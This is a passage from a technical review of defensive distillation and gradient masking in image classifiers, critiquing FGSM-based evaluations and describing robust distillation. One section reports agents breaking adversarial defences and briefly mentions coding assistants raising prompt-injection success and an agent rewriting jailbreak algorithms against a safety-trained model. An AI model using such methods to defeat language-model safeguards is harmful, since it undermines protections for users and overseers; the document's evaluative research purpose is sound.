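| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training at ε = 0.15 also masked gradients, since the substitute-based attack worked far better than the direct attack. Training at ε = 0.3 removed that advantage, and at the larger attack budget the direct attack was almost three times as successful as the substitute-based one. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against changes of a realistic size is more promising than defending against infinitesimal ones. The figures of about 1% are still weak evidence of robustness, because both columns use FGSM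 and the network had trained on FGSM examples of the same size.

By 2017 the inventors of defensive distillation had accepted that it masked gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* describes the original defence as destroying the gradients that FGSM and JSMA rely on "instead of reducing the model's error". They also tested their revised version on adversarial examples transferred from both defended and undefended networks of the same design.

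### An unexplained FGSM result

Dividing the logits by $T$ made the L-BFGS search work again, but Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still protected the network against FGSM. If rounding were the whole problem, the division should have made every gradient attack work again. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon" and gave no success rates. They cite the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but that report tests plain FGSM and does not mention dividing the logits.

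As with JSMA's failure on the logits, larger logits cannot be the whole explanation, because the division would then restore the ordinary network exactly.

One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that a single long step is a worse approximation on a distilled network. When the network is confident, targeted FGSM on the divided logits follows the signs of the gradient of the gap between the top logit and the target's. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduces the same gap, so it starts from practically the same slopes, and it reached every target. The slopes at the original picture are therefore a usable starting point, but FGSM cannot correct its direction afterwards. If distillation makes the logits curve more on the way to the boundary, FGSM would miss more often. Running the basic iterative method on the divided logits would test this.

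The substitute experiment fits the conjecture fairly well. Images made with a single FGSM step on a substitute fooled distilled networks, so adversarial examples exist one step away, in a direction that the distilled network's own gradient may not give. However, any wrong class counted as a success in that experiment, while Carlini and Wagner's FGSM had to reach a chosen one. Targeted FGSM often failed even on their ordinary MNIST network, so some of the apparent protection could come from a slight weakening of an already weak attack. Katzir and Elovici's targeted FGSM worked on a distilled network even without the division, but their network had only two classes, so there was only one wrong class to target.

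*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares distillation with gradient regularisation, a training method that penalises steep slopes. It reports that distillation resists white-box FGSM in a qualitatively different way, and can leave a network more vulnerable to attack than one with no defence. This is another reason to doubt that distillation simply makes a network smoother.

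### Obfuscated gradients

After 2016, researchers increasingly tested defences with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and some new defences seemed to withstand both. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation budgets that the defences' own papers had set.

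They found three ways in which a defence can obfuscate gradients, and developed an attack technique for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, or because the arithmetic is unstable. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Pixels of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the slope is zero. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output, but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it pushes the pixel past 0.45, where the rounded value jumps to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Leaving the rounding out of both calculations would be simpler, but on the defences where they tried this kind of shortcut, it was many times less effective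 or failed.

*Stochastic gradients* arise when a defence randomly alters the image or the network on each run. The gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs.

*Exploding and vanishing gradients* come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop to clean up each picture. An attacker can avoid needing the loop's gradient by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

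Defensive distillation seems to be a case of shattered gradients, since its zero gradients come from limited numerical precision. Its inventors did not intend this effect, but training the network at a high temperature and then running it at temperature 1 makes it almost inevitable.

The six completely broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55% on MNIST. According to Athalye and colleagues, the seventh defence's underlying principle gives no protection, but the theoretically optimal attack failed because of imperfections in the real system. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8 brightness levels, and a related method kept 15% at half that budget. Athalye and colleagues' attacks fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on some pictures, but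 the results were consistent with the robustness its paper had reported.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients. The right-hand column applies each to defensive distillation.

| Warning sign | In distilled networks |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | Probably absent |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | Present |
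| An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Present |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Probably absent |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Present, where gradients round to zero |

If an iterative attack does worse than a one-step attack, it has probably got stuck. But where the gradient is exactly zero, both fail, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. In Katzir and Elovici's tests, the one-step and iterative attacks both failed when untargeted and both worked when targeted.

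A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never work better than a white-box one. In the substitute experiment, the black-box attack did work better against distilled networks, and this is the clearest of the five signs of gradient masking.

An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, because a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, and the network then has to give every picture the same label. Carlini and Wagner set no size limit, but every earlier attack they tried still failed on their distilled networks. The original 2015 test could not have revealed this, because it stopped JSMA at 112 pixels. Such failures do not always indicate masking, however. Targeted FGSM also stays well below 100% success on ordinary networks, because the attack itself is weak.

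Athalye and colleagues suggest a random search of 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget. Random changes have to be far larger than calculated ones to alter a label, so this search would probably find no adversarial examples on a distilled network, even though some are close by.

The last sign is present because a larger ε does not help FGSM when every slope is zero.

Defensive distillation probably doesn't show two of the five signs of gradient masking, so an evaluator who checked only for those two would have found nothing wrong with it. Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking.

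### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator works out what could make standard attacks fail on a particular defence, then builds an attack that avoids the problem. Dividing a distilled network's logits by $T$ is a very simple example.

Gradient masking is still a problem. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent evaluations and describes two cases from 2025. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings of its batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification, had looked robust because evaluators computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and took too few samples of its random output. Its robustness collapsed when both errors were corrected, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

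Talluri also presents a toolkit for screening networks for masking before running the computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged were masked. This figure accounts only for false alarms, so the toolkit could still miss most masked networks.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, change the training data as well as the attack. They choose training images that a reference network places near a class boundary, relabel them with the runner-up class, and include these "canaries" in the defended network's training data. They then use 20 steps of PGD to push each canary that the network has learned back to its original label. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and 1% canaries, an ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of images, while the audit recovered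 the original label for 91.10% of the learned canaries.

The gap is less alarming than it looks because the canaries sit near a boundary by design, and PGD only has to move them towards their true class. The audit is useful for finding a defence's weakest points, which an average hides, but it does not estimate how often the defence would fail on ordinary pictures. It also relies on PGD, so masked gradients could make a network look better here too.

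### Can AI agents break defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and breaking a single defence earns little academic reward. Published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. Their benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, in which published defences are rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It counts as having broken the defence if the classifier's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

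The agent works through four steps: run the defended network, make it differentiable, try FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extend FGSM to an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on the real code in the March 2025 version, completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, respectively. Most of the failures came before any attack began, often because the agent could not rewrite complicated code in a usable form. One agent supplied its own gradient for an operation that had none by returning the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. The agent could take steps along obfuscated gradients, which had also misled human evaluators, but it never worked out how to repair them.

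For the conference version a few months later, also called *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had stronger models to test:

| Agent | Real research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Opus 4 was barely better than the older model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many of the real implementations, so the exercises are a poor guide to practical ability. Breaking an implementation in this benchmark does not prove that the published defence fails, because some implementations may be simplified or use poor settings.

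These figures are for models from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. Agents have since succeeded at related work on language models. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants with access to the code of three defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads) raised attack success by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent rewrite existing attack algorithms. Its best versions succeeded on up to 40% of harmful requests to a safety-trained language model, compared with 10% or less for the older methods.

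## Later experiments that still report protection

Many researchers who still test defensive distillation report that it resists attack. Most use FGSM, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls the most widely used method for evaluating robustness. Papernot and McDaniel reported resistance to FGSM in 2016, so the newer results are not surprising. But several of these experiments have flaws that make it hard to tell what the researchers measured.

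### Two attacks with the same results

Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compared FGSM with the Carlini-Wagner attack on three pretrained ImageNet networks, then tested distillation against both. The work was a student project at Praxis Tech School in Kolkata. The table gives the top-1 error under FGSM, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong.

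| Network | No attack | ε = 1% | Highest error | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 10.16% | 77.88% | 91.80% (at 5%) | 90.74% |
| DenseNet-201 | 13.92% | 78.94% | 94.66% (at 6%) | 94.12% |
| VGG-19 | 19.88% | 92.86% | 98.10% (at 4%) | 97.36% |

The results for the Carlini-Wagner attack are almost identical to those for the fast gradient sign method. Sarkar and colleagues ran both attacks on three networks at ten values of ε, and all 30 top-1 error rates match to the last digit. Of the 30 top-5 error rates, which count a picture as wrong only if the true class is not among the network's first five choices, 26 match and the other four differ by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. Sarkar and colleagues noticed that the errors were "mostly the same" and left the explanation to future work.

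The most likely explanation is that both runs produced nearly the same altered pictures. For three pictures of sharks, Sarkar and colleagues list the network's five highest confidences after each attack. All fifteen numbers agree to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the two attacks were different.

The use of ε is also odd, because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack has no such setting. It searches for the smallest change that works. If someone added a limit, raising it should not make a good search less successful, since every picture allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. Yet the error under the supposed Carlini-Wagner attack falls slightly at high ε, as it does under FGSM, which can overshoot.

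The Carlini-Wagner runs took 25 to 35 seconds per batch, against about 2 seconds for FGSM, so the code was doing more than a single step. It may have repeated the same step or discarded the result of its search, but we can't tell from the published report. In either case, the ImageNet results are evidence about FGSM but probably not about the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### What an ε of 1% means

Sarkar and colleagues write that an ε of 2% changes a pixel by approximately one brightness level out of 255, but 2% of the full range would be about five levels. An ε of 1% may therefore not mean 1% of the range, which would be about 2.5 levels.

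The figures fit if ε was measured on normalised pixels. Code for ImageNet networks usually subtracts the average colour from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.02 after this step equals about 0.0045 before it, or 1.15 brightness levels. The 1% setting is about 0.6 levels and the 10% setting about 6. If so, the networks were even more fragile than the percentages suggest.

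UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a university teaching notebook, applies FGSM to normalised pixels in this way and describes 0.02 as a change of "about 1" level. It supplies 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five for each of 1,000 classes, in a folder called "TinyImageNet". Sarkar and colleagues probably used the same pictures, because they report 157 batches, the number needed for 5,000 pictures in batches of 32, and all their error rates are multiples of 0.02 points, or one picture in 5,000. If they did use them, the largest difference between their two attacks comes from three pictures, and they were mistaken in describing the data as Tiny ImageNet, a different dataset with 200 classes.

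### Distillation on CIFAR-10

Sarkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and used its soft labels at $T = 100$ to train a ResNeXt-50. They report that the accuracy of an undistilled ResNeXt-50 fell from 0.79 to 0.55 under the FGSM attack, and that distillation raised the accuracy under attack to 0.87. Distillation did not improve accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The experiment differs from defensive distillation in two ways. It used a larger network to train a smaller one, as in ordinary compression, whereas Papernot and colleagues used the same architecture for both. Its training loss also combined the soft labels with the correct labels, while the original defence used soft labels alone. Either change could affect accuracy or the size of the logits, so the experiment is not a direct replication.

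The figure of 0.87 is hard to interpret because it is higher than the undistilled network's accuracy without any attack. FGSM is very unlikely to raise accuracy, so if 0.87 is the accuracy under attack, the distilled network must have scored at least about 0.87 on clean pictures. Some of the apparent protection would then be due to better training. Both networks trained for only ten epochs, and the undistilled one had low accuracy for CIFAR-10.

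Better training would not account for all of it, though. The undistilled network kept 70% of its clean accuracy under attack (0.55 / 0.79), and the distilled one must have kept at least 87%, since its clean accuracy cannot exceed 1. This comparison assumes both figures come from the same ε, which Sarkar and colleagues do not state. The 0.87 may instead be the distilled network's accuracy on clean pictures, in which case it does not measure resistance to FGSM.

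The Carlini-Wagner result appears only as a graph. It is consistent with the 2016 finding that the attack defeats distilled networks, but hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results. If the Carlini-Wagner code had again produced the same pictures as FGSM, a network that resisted one attack should have resisted the other. Either the code behaved differently in the two experiments, or one of the results is wrong.

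### The 2023 MNIST study

Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, had run a similar experiment a year earlier. Jaydip Sen also supervised the 2024 project, so the two studies are not independent. They trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 MNIST digits, distilled it at $T = 100$, and attacked both versions with FGSM on 10,000 other digits. These are some of the accuracies:

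| ε | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.98% | 92.91% |
| 0.05 | 93.66% | 92.16% |
| 0.1 | 85.56% | 92.11% |
| 0.2 | 54.05% | 91.31% |
| 0.3 | 27.27% | 91.11% |

(The last distilled entry is uncertain. The original table lists 9,291 correct digits next to an accuracy of 0.9111, and the text gives 92.91%. The lower figure fits the trend, and 9,291 is also the count for ε = 0, so it is probably a copying error.)

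Distillation lowered this network's clean accuracy by four percentage points, compared with less than half a point for Papernot and colleagues at $T = 20$ on MNIST. The undefended network remained more accurate up to ε = 0.05, but the distilled network was far more accurate at ε = 0.3.

The distilled network's accuracy barely depends on ε. Compared with no attack, the largest ε changed the outcome for about 180 of 10,000 digits. This insensitivity is a warning sign of gradient masking, and it suggests that FGSM returned nearly every digit unchanged. Counting the digits that FGSM altered would have tested this directly.

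Sen and colleagues left testing the Carlini-Wagner attack to future work, but they warn that distillation is less robust against it and call the defence "not foolproof". Their measurements are therefore compatible with the 2016 results, but calling the distilled network "robust" against FGSM is misleading about why the attack failed.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent test is in *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its defence trains three students on one teacher's soft labels and averages the students' logits. All the networks have the same design. Each class has its own temperature. The correct class gets the lowest temperature in a chosen range, and the other classes get the remaining temperatures in an order that varies between students.

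All the attacks were untargeted. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD had a budget of 0.1, and the two iterative attacks each took ten steps of 0.01. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the individual students.

| Attack | Teacher | Students, T = 2–11 | Students, T = 10–19 | Students, T = 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.80% | 87.33% | 64.73% | 36.43% |
| Basic iterative | 99.50% | 99.57% | 69.10% | 41.83% |
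| PGD | 99.50% | 99.97% | 94.60% | 87.80% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Carlini-Wagner row shows no protection at any temperature, although the FGSM row alone would suggest that higher temperatures make the network much more robust. Averaging the three students hardly changes these results. At the highest temperatures, the ensemble's figures are 34.90%, 40.50%, 88.70% and 100%.

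The basic iterative method and PGD had the same budget, step size and number of steps, so if both were used in their usual forms, they differed only in PGD's random start. The random start had no effect on the teacher but more than doubled the success rate on the high-temperature students, probably because the gradient is zero at many of the original pictures but usable nearby. Naseem and colleagues instead attribute the lower success rates to smoother decision boundaries.

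The teacher also trained at a high temperature ($T = 20$), and Xuan and colleagues found that such training alone can stop untargeted PGD when the network runs at temperature 1. Yet FGSM and PGD both fooled the teacher easily. Perhaps the attacks on the teacher kept the temperature at 20, which would have preserved the gradient. If so, the comparison between teacher and students would partly compare two ways of running the attack. Naseem and colleagues do not report the temperature they used for the attacks.

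Their MNIST results also suggest that the Carlini-Wagner attack stopped too early. It fooled the teacher on only 30.50% of digits, while PGD fooled it on 54.20%. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, so it should succeed on every digit. They allowed at most 100 steps for each value of $c$, compared with the 1,000 that Carlini and Wagner found to be enough.

In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared their own defence, which cleans pictures before classification, with defensive distillation. On CIFAR-10 the distilled network kept 45.62% accuracy under FGSM, 49.30% under the basic iterative method and 41.47% under PGD. On MNIST it kept 84.75%, 87.24% and 75.29% under the same three attacks. Here too, PGD lowered accuracy more than the basic iterative method did. Pramanick and colleagues give no temperature for the distilled network and did not run the Carlini-Wagner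 attack.

Their attacks also seem to have been weak. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison kept 64.81% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues' network kept only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at a smaller budget of 8 levels. A distilled network's 41% accuracy under such a weak attack is no reason to think it would withstand a stronger one.

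Another 2025 study is too incomplete to count as evidence either way. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar report that distillation cut attack success by 38% on pictures of skin lesions and helped less against PGD. They give neither a temperature nor a value of ε. The only attack they describe in their methods is Nightshade, which corrupts training pictures and does not attack a finished classifier. They also report that distillation made classification 15% slower, which defensive distillation should not do.

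### How the claim gets repeated

Papers often say that defensive distillation stops simple attacks but not advanced ones. Pramanick and colleagues write that defensive distillation and adversarial training are effective against "simpler and early-stage attacks", and Fox and colleagues write that FGSM might fail against distillation where the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds. Both statements describe the published results fairly, but they make it sound as though attackers must work harder to beat the defence, when the 2016 attack on distilled networks mainly required dividing the logits by a number.

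*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes distillation as effective against white-box attacks and vulnerable to black-box ones, although white-box attacks had broken it in 2016. The survey also gives the defence's best performance as 95.8% on MNIST, which is suspiciously close to 95.89%, the rate at which the attack succeeded against Papernot and colleagues' undefended network. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation did not stop the Carlini-Wagner attack, but states a few sentences later that distillation enhances robustness.

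Some papers also treat defensive distillation as a standard technique. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025), a paper on optimisation methods, uses it to make an MNIST network more robust before attacking it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among current strategies for protecting systems that learn by trial and error.

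### What resistance to FGSM is worth

A network that fails the FGSM test is not robust, but passing shows only that one step, calculated from the network's own gradient, did not change the label.

Even this protection could be useful. Suppose an attacker has to alter live video and has time for only one gradient calculation per frame. The attacker accepts any wrong class and uses the distilled network exactly as supplied, at temperature 1. Judging by the MNIST results, FGSM would fail on almost every frame, and the owner would have gained this protection with a second training run. Dividing the logits by the temperature might not help the attacker, since Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after that change.

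However, the attacker could prepare an ordinary network in advance and calculate the single gradient on that. This worked against distilled networks in Papernot and colleagues' substitute experiment, and it still takes only one step per picture. The attacker could also use targeted FGSM, at least with two classes, where Katzir and Elovici found that it succeeded. A third option is to take a small random step before the gradient step, which the 2025 survey describes for networks trained on one-step attacks. Nobody in these studies tried the random step with FGSM on a distilled network, but the PGD results suggest that it could help.

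The limit of one gradient is also rather artificial, because most attackers who can calculate one can calculate ten. With ten, PGD fooled Naseem and colleagues' high-temperature students on 87.80% of pictures. So the defence protects only against an attacker who is short of time and either unaware of the defence or unwilling to use another network.

### What a convincing replication would need

*Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison designed for students, uses PGD as well as FGSM because one attack is not enough. For distilled networks, even those two can fail for the same reason. A replication that could change the verdict on defensive distillation would need the following:

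1. **The original defence and proper controls.** Both networks should have the same design, and the second should learn only from soft labels at the stated temperature. The controls should include an ordinary network with as much training, one distilled at $T = 1$, and one trained at high temperature on hard labels. These would separate the effects of extra training, soft labels and temperature.

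2. **A clear budget.** The researchers should give ε in brightness levels, convert it correctly if the code normalises pixels, and keep altered pictures within the valid range. They should report each network's clean accuracy and use the same test pictures for all of them.

3. **Attacks that work on the undefended network.** With a large enough budget, PGD should succeed on every picture. The Carlini-Wagner attack should do so without a budget, and its results should include the size of the changes. If two different attacks give identical results, the code needs checking before anyone tests a defence with it.

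4. **Attacks adapted to distillation.** These should include the basic iterative method and PGD with random starts, both targeted and untargeted, run on the logits divided by $T$ and again with the logit gap as the loss. AutoAttack, with its DLR loss, would be a useful addition.

5. **Attacks that don't need the distilled network's gradient.** The researchers should transfer high-confidence examples from an ordinary network, and run an attack that uses only labels, such as the Boundary Attack.

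6. **The worst result for each picture.** A picture should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. The researchers should plot this robust accuracy against ε until it reaches zero, and repeat the training several times to see how much the curves vary by chance.

If distillation protects the network, its accuracy should stay clearly above that of all the controls on this last plot. Given the earlier measurements, a modest gain on CIFAR-10 would not be surprising, but accuracy close to the clean level under perturbations of 8 brightness levels would contradict the results of every strong attack published since 2016.

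## Later uses of distillation for robustness

After 2016, Papernot and McDaniel revised their defensive distillation method, still without training on adversarial examples. Other researchers combined adversarial training with distillation, using one network (the teacher) to supply labels for another (the student). This combination, called robust distillation, is the form researchers still develop.

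### The 2017 revision

The revised defence in *Extending Defensive Distillation* keeps the softmax temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits. The first network trains on ordinary hard labels and is then used to estimate how uncertain its predictions are for each training image.

It does this with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Networks normally use dropout only during training, but Papernot and McDaniel left it on, ran each picture through the network $N = 20$ times and recorded the logits $z^m(x)$ of each pass. The uncertainty is the variance of the logits around their mean $\bar z(x)$, added up over the classes:

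$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_j \big(z^m_j(x) - \bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for pictures it should reject. If $l$ is the correct class and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty for any picture, the new label is

$$k(x)_l = 1 - \alpha\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}} \qquad k(x)_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

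and zero for every other class, with $\alpha = 0.9$. Suppose a handwritten 7 has an uncertainty of 3 and the maximum is 12. Its label is then 0.775 for "7" and 0.225 for "outlier". The most uncertain picture gets 0.1 for its correct digit and 0.9 for "outlier", so the second network learns to reject it.

These labels contain no information about which digits look alike. In 2015 the defence's inventors attributed the protection to that information, so the revision keeps the two-network procedure but drops the original explanation for it.

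A penalty on the logits is meant to deal with very small changes. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it compares the largest wrong logit with the correct one:

$$-\gamma \cdot \max\Big(\max_{j \neq l,\,\text{outlier}} z_j(x) - z_l(x),\ \kappa\Big)$$

with $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $\kappa = 40$. As printed, this would do almost nothing. A wrong logit is rarely 40 above the correct one, so the outer maximum is nearly always 40, a constant with no gradient. The signs are probably misprinted, and the code may have pushed the correct logit to lead by up to 40.

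Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision only on MNIST. The defended network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for the same design without the defence, and it rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. They attacked it with a fast gradient attack, JSMA and a Carlini-Wagner-style search that used the AdaDelta optimiser. On the undefended network, the three attacks caused errors on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of digits.

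Papernot and McDaniel report the defended network's results only as graphs, in which a digit counts as handled if the network either labels it correctly or rejects it. By this measure, the network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an $L_2$ distance below 4. Beyond a distance of 5, the changes began to alter the digits themselves. The AdaDelta search still succeeded when the attacker set the margin κ between 2 and 2.5, as they acknowledge. This weakness is more serious than the narrow range suggests, because the attacker chooses κ and needs only one value that works.

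Examples transferred from other networks worked about as well as the direct attacks, so there was no clear sign of gradient masking. But Papernot and McDaniel ran the two slower attacks on fewer digits and called the whole evaluation preliminary.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem, raising the loss, inside the ordinary training problem of lowering it:

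$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures. For each batch, the usual procedure is:

1. Run PGD against the current network to alter every picture within the budget.
2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, with their correct labels.
3. Change the weights to lower that loss.

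The attack in step 1 makes this slow. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues needed 41 hours to train MobileNetV2, a small network, this way on one graphics card. Distilling the same network on unaltered pictures took 5 hours.

Adversarial training uses the extra computation to search for altered pictures with PGD, and a class boundary inside the budget raises the loss whenever PGD finds it. The network can't avoid this by enlarging its logits, because multiplying them by 100 increases the loss on any altered picture that is on the wrong side of the boundary. The defensive distillation loss involves only unaltered pictures, so a network can reach a low loss while its class boundaries stay as close to the pictures as before.

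A network can also lower this loss without becoming robust, by making the training attack fail. This happened in Papernot and colleagues' experiments when they trained on small FGSM changes, but PGD is harder to defeat this way.

The measurements support this account. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. The RobustBench leaderboard lists their network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points lower. By contrast, the success rate of attacks on distilled CIFAR-10 networks rose from 5% in the original tests to 100% within a year.

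Adversarial training tends to overfit. Accuracy under attack on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on training images.

### What robust distillation changes

Large networks usually gain more from adversarial training than small ones, but phones and other small devices need small networks. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained a large network adversarially and used it as the teacher for a small one, a method they called Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD).

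Let $p(x)$ be the teacher's probabilities and $q(x)$ the student's, both at temperature $T$. Defensive distillation solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[-\sum_i p(x)_i \log q(x)_i\Big]$$

The ARD loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\alpha T^2\, \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change within the budget that most raises the student's loss for the correct label, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Goldblum and colleagues normally set $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term. The KL term differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so for training purposes the loss becomes

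$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[-\sum_i p(x)_i \log q(x+\delta)_i\Big]$$

The only new symbol is $\delta$, the change made to the picture. The student has to reproduce, on the altered picture, the teacher's prediction for the original. The source of that prediction, $p(x)$, also differs.

| Method | Teacher | Pictures the student trains on | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Same design, ordinary pictures, high temperature | Original | Teacher's probabilities |
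| Adversarial training | None | Altered | Correct class |
| Robust distillation | Adversarially trained, usually larger | Altered | Teacher's probabilities |

Soft labels also set an optimal gap between the student's logits, whereas with hard labels, widening the correct class's lead always lowers the loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show that at temperature 1 the optimal gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "fox", the student's "cat" logit should be 1.25 higher than its "fox" logit, and a larger gap raises the loss.

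### How much comes from the teacher

Goldblum and colleagues tried robust and undefended teachers, and trained the student on original or altered pictures. The table gives results for a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. WideResNet is a much larger network, and TRADES is the variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on original and altered pictures.

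| Teacher (its robust accuracy) | Student's pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, adversarial training | Altered | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Undefended ResNet-18 (0%) | Original | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Undefended ResNet-18 (0%) | Altered | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust ResNet-18 (44.46%) | Original | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Robust ResNet-18 (44.46%) | Altered | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Robust WideResNet (45.75%) | Original | 92.49% | 5.46% |
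| TRADES WideResNet (56.61%) | Original | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| TRADES WideResNet (56.61%) | Altered | 82.63% | 50.42% |

A student trained on adversarial examples reached 44.61% even though its teacher had no robustness. A robust teacher raised this to 50.22%, only 3.3 points above adversarial training without a teacher. Most of the protection therefore comes from the adversarial examples, and distillation adds a modest improvement.

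The student in the second row has 0.0% even though it trained at a high temperature ($T = 30$), like the distilled networks that resisted PGD in the recent tests. This is probably because its teacher did not train at a high temperature. A student that matches its teacher at $T = 30$ copies the teacher's logits, which have their ordinary size if the teacher trained at temperature 1. In defensive distillation the teacher also trains at a high temperature, so the student copies logits that are already oversized.

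Temperature made little difference to students distilled from the robust ResNet-18 either. Students trained on original images had a robust accuracy of 35.44% at $T = 1$ and 38.65% at $T = 100$.

The gains also persisted under longer attacks. The student of the TRADES network had 49.98% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD and 50.30% under 20 steps with 100 restarts, almost the same as in the standard test.

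It is less clear whether a student can inherit robustness by training on original pictures alone. Goldblum and colleagues emphasise the 38.21% in the fourth row, but two of their other robust teachers passed on far less. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, a student had 1.30% robust accuracy, compared with its teacher's 28.36%, but reached 27.64% when trained on altered pictures. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes matching the two networks' pixel gradients as well. Melis and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 teacher and student of the same design. At 8/255 the teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy and the student 0.52%. The 38.21% looks like the exception, and a student that needs to be robust should train on altered pictures.

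### From 2021 to DARD

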